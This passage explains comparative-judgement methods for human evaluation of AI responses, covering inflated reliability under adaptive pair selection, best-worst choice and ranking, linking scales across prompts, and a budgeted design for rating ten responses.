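Suppose judges toss a coin for every choice in a Swiss tournament of eight items. Winners meet winners in the second round, and the two items with two wins each meet in the third. One item finishes with three wins, the last over a previously unbeaten opponent. The model therefore gives it a high strength estimate. Because the tournament pairs items with similar records, the top item is unlikely to meet the bottom one, which would beat it half the time.

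Alastair Pollitt, who had developed the adaptive method, objected that the simulations didn't resemble real assessments. Bramley and Vitello responded with an experiment on 150 English essays. One group of examiners compared adaptively chosen pairs, about 14 per essay, and another compared random pairs, about 13 per essay. The reported reliability was 0.97 for the adaptive pairs and 0.72 for the random ones. The adaptive figure fell to 0.84 when Bramley and Vitello corrected the stretched scale using a complete set of comparisons among 20 of the essays.

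Adaptive selection may therefore have had a real advantage, though much smaller than the reported figures suggested. But the scale from random pairs correlated slightly better with other measures of the essays, so the adaptive scale wasn't clearly more valid.

Hamilton and Tawn (2024) reanalysed these data in *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement*. Without a penalty, the essays' scale values had a standard deviation of 4.60 when estimated from the adaptive comparisons and 1.52 when estimated from all the comparisons together. They also used a penalty that treats every item as having won and lost a fraction of a comparison against every other item. This reduced the adaptive figure to between 1.4 and 1.9, depending on the penalty's strength.

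They also proposed a more general correction. The analyst uses the estimated scale values and the same selection rule to simulate the entire assessment many times, then measures how much the new estimates overshoot and subtracts that amount. In simulations, this nearly eliminated the bias. But it requires the exact selection rule, which Hamilton and Tawn couldn't obtain for the essay experiment, so evaluators should save theirs.

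The software's developers eventually acknowledged the problem. According to Kimbell, they recommended keeping paired items at least 1.5 to 2.5 apart in log-odds and comparing each item at least 12 to 15 times before trusting the reliability. Bramley thought a minimum gap of 1.5 was sensible but asked whether adaptive selection was still worth using.

The formula for information supports Bramley's doubt. If the scale values have a standard deviation of 1.9 in log-odds, which Bramley thought realistic, a random pair provides on average 50% as much information as an even pair. A pair exactly 1.5 apart provides 60%. Adaptive selection helps more when items differ greatly, because most random pairs are then too lopsided to be useful. For ten similar AI responses, the gain would be small.

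AI researchers still cite the older reliabilities. *UI-Bench* (Jung, Garcinuno and Mateega, 2025), in which 194 professionals compared websites made by ten AI tools, justifies using pairwise comparison by citing reliabilities of 0.95 to 0.97 from adaptive assessments of schoolwork. Those reliabilities were published in 2012, three years before Bramley and Wheadon's simulations, and adaptive selection may have inflated them.

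UI-Bench's ranking may be dependable, since each tool appeared in about 815 comparisons. But its pair selection is also partly adaptive, so its dependability should be checked using its own votes. The most direct check is to split the judges into two random groups and correlate the resulting scales. Kimbell reports that two panels ranked the same essays with reliabilities of about 0.95, but their rankings correlated at only 0.64. Where possible, the pairs should also be selected independently for each group, because a shared adaptive selection could make both scales err in the same direction.

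### Best-worst choice and ranking

People can also judge several responses at once. In best-worst choice, they pick the best and the worst of a set, usually of four. With four responses, this gives the order of five of the six pairs, all except the middle two. A full ranking gives the order of all six.

But the settled pairs aren't independent. If A ranks above B and B above C, then A must rank above C, so the third pair adds no information. The table shows how much information each task provides if the four responses are equally good and people choose according to Luce's formula.

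| Task | Responses to read | Pairs settled | Equivalent number of separate choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose between two | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Pick the best of four | 4 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Pick the best and worst of four | 4 | 5 | 2.8 |
| Rank all four | 4 | 6 | 3.8 |

A judge who reads four responses as two separate pairs makes two choices. Picking the best and worst of the four gives 1.4 times as much information for the same reading, and ranking all four gives 1.9 times as much. Either method can save a lot of work when reading takes most of the time, as it does with long answers. Nine well-chosen sets of four include every pair of ten responses, so a judge could cover all 45 pairs by reading 36 responses instead of 90.

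Analysts often convert rankings into pairs, and Aczel and colleagues suggest doing so to extend their model to rankings. But treating the six pairs from a ranking of four items as independent makes the standard errors at least 20% too small. Resampling whole rankings, or all of a judge's rankings together, avoids this.

Most of the evidence on the reliability of best-worst choice compares it with ratings, not with pairs. In 2017, Svetlana Kiritchenko and Saif Mohammad had people judge how positive or negative words and short phrases were, and found best-worst choice more reliable than ratings for the same number of annotations. Short phrases take seconds to read and are easy to remember, but people judging four long AI responses may forget the first by the time they reach the last. The other responses in a set can also affect how people judge each one. No study seems to have compared pairs,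 best-worst choice and ranking for long AI responses with equal working time for each method.

### Joining scales from different prompts

If people compare only responses to the same prompt, the responses to each prompt form a separate group, and each group's scale has its own zero point. Putting all the responses on one scale requires comparisons across prompts.

Picture-quality researchers met the same problem when people compared only versions of the same picture. In 2018, Emin Zerman and colleagues found that the relation between scales from pairwise comparisons and ordinary quality ratings varied from picture to picture. Adding comparisons between different pictures made the two measures agree more closely and made the scales less uncertain.

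*Perceptually Aligned Evaluation of Style Transfer* (Deng, Ioannou and colleagues, 2026) did this on a larger scale, using programs that redraw a photograph in the style of a painting. Twelve methods each applied 12 styles to six photographs, giving 864 images. These formed 72 groups, each containing the 12 methods' versions of one photograph in one style.

People first cast 17,568 votes comparing images within the same group, which left 72 separate scales. People then cast another 17,040 votes comparing images from different groups, choosing the image that better combined its own photograph and style. These votes joined all 864 images into one connected set.

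The second task was harder, and agreement on overall preference fell from a Cohen's kappa of 0.55 to 0.42 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). In Deng and colleagues' simulations, the rankings within groups became almost perfect after about 12,000 comparisons. Joining them into an overall ranking that had a correlation of 0.95 with the true one took about 14,000 comparisons across groups.

In principle, 71 comparisons could connect 72 groups, but an error in any connection shifts every response in one group relative to every response in another. Even with 100 comparisons between responses to two prompts, the offset between the prompts' scales has a standard error of at least 0.13. Spreading the comparisons over many responses prevents one ambiguous response from determining the offset.

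Comparing answers to the same prompt is enough to choose the best answer to that prompt. It is also enough to find which AI model usually gives better answers, as long as the models answer the same prompts. Comparisons across prompts are needed to find where a model's answers are weakest, or to give scores the same meaning on every prompt.

Such comparisons can be awkward with text, because people would have to decide whether an explanation of photosynthesis answers its question better than a poem fulfils its request. It is often easier to link the prompts by asking whether each response meets a concrete standard (see "Answer formats from forced choice to ratings").

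### A plan for ten responses

Suppose an evaluator wants a dependable scale for ten responses to one prompt. The complete design has 45 pairs. Each of 24 judges sees every pair once, with 12 judges seeing it in one order and 12 in the other. A few days later, each judge sees five of the pairs again in the opposite order. These hidden repeats should include both close pairs and pairs with a clear winner.

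Before looking at the results, the evaluator randomly sets aside four judges, two for each order. The evaluator fits the scale to the other 20 judges' choices, then tests how well it predicts the choices of the four. Setting aside whole judges is a stricter test than setting aside scattered votes, because it shows whether the scale works for new people. The evaluator can then fit the final scale to all 24 judges' choices.

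The middle column of the table counts the judgments. The last column shows what to do with half the budget.

| Part of the plan | Full budget | Half the budget |
|---|---|---|
| Main judges, all 45 pairs | 20 judges: 900 | 6 judges: 270 |
| Further judges, 30 closest pairs | none | 6 judges: 180 |
| Reserved judges, all 45 pairs | 4 judges: 180 | 2 judges: 90 |
| Hidden repeats, 5 per judge | 24 judges: 120 | 12 judges: 60 |
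| Total | 1,200 | 600 |

With the full budget, the 900 main judgments give a standard error of about 0.13 for the difference between closely matched responses, which is small enough to distinguish a 60–40 preference from an even split. The true error will be larger if judges disagree with each other, so the evaluator should calculate it by resampling judges. The 120 repeats estimate self-agreement with a standard error of about four percentage points. The 180 reserved judgments can reveal only large failures of the scale, but reserves from several prompts can be combined to detect smaller ones.

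When the budget is halved, the most lopsided pairs should be cut first. If neighbouring responses are 0.3 apart, people prefer the better neighbour 62% of the time, and the best response almost always beats the worst. The 15 most lopsided pairs then take up a third of the judgments but provide only 14% of the information.

The evaluator doesn't know at the start which pairs these are, so in the smaller plan six judges first compare all 45 pairs, and six others then compare only the 30 that turned out closest. This mild form of adaptation still tests the top and bottom of the scale, because every pair gets some judgments.

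Dropping lopsided pairs saves only some of the 600 judgments, and the rest must be saved by using fewer judges. Together, these cuts increase the standard errors by about 34%. Halving the number of judgments for every pair would increase them by 41%, so an evaluator who prefers that simpler design loses little precision.

An evaluator who has to cut judgments should cut the repeats and the reserved judges last. Together they make up only a quarter of the budget, and without them the evaluator can't tell an inconsistent judge from a divided group or check the scale on new people. Showing pairs in both orders adds no judgments, so cutting it would save nothing.

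At two minutes per judgment, the full plan takes 40 hours for a single prompt. A developer with thousands of prompts could run it on about ten and collect one or two judgments for each of the others. The developer could use the full results to estimate the order effect, the judges' consistency and the scale's fit, then apply those estimates to the remaining prompts if the prompts and judges are similar.
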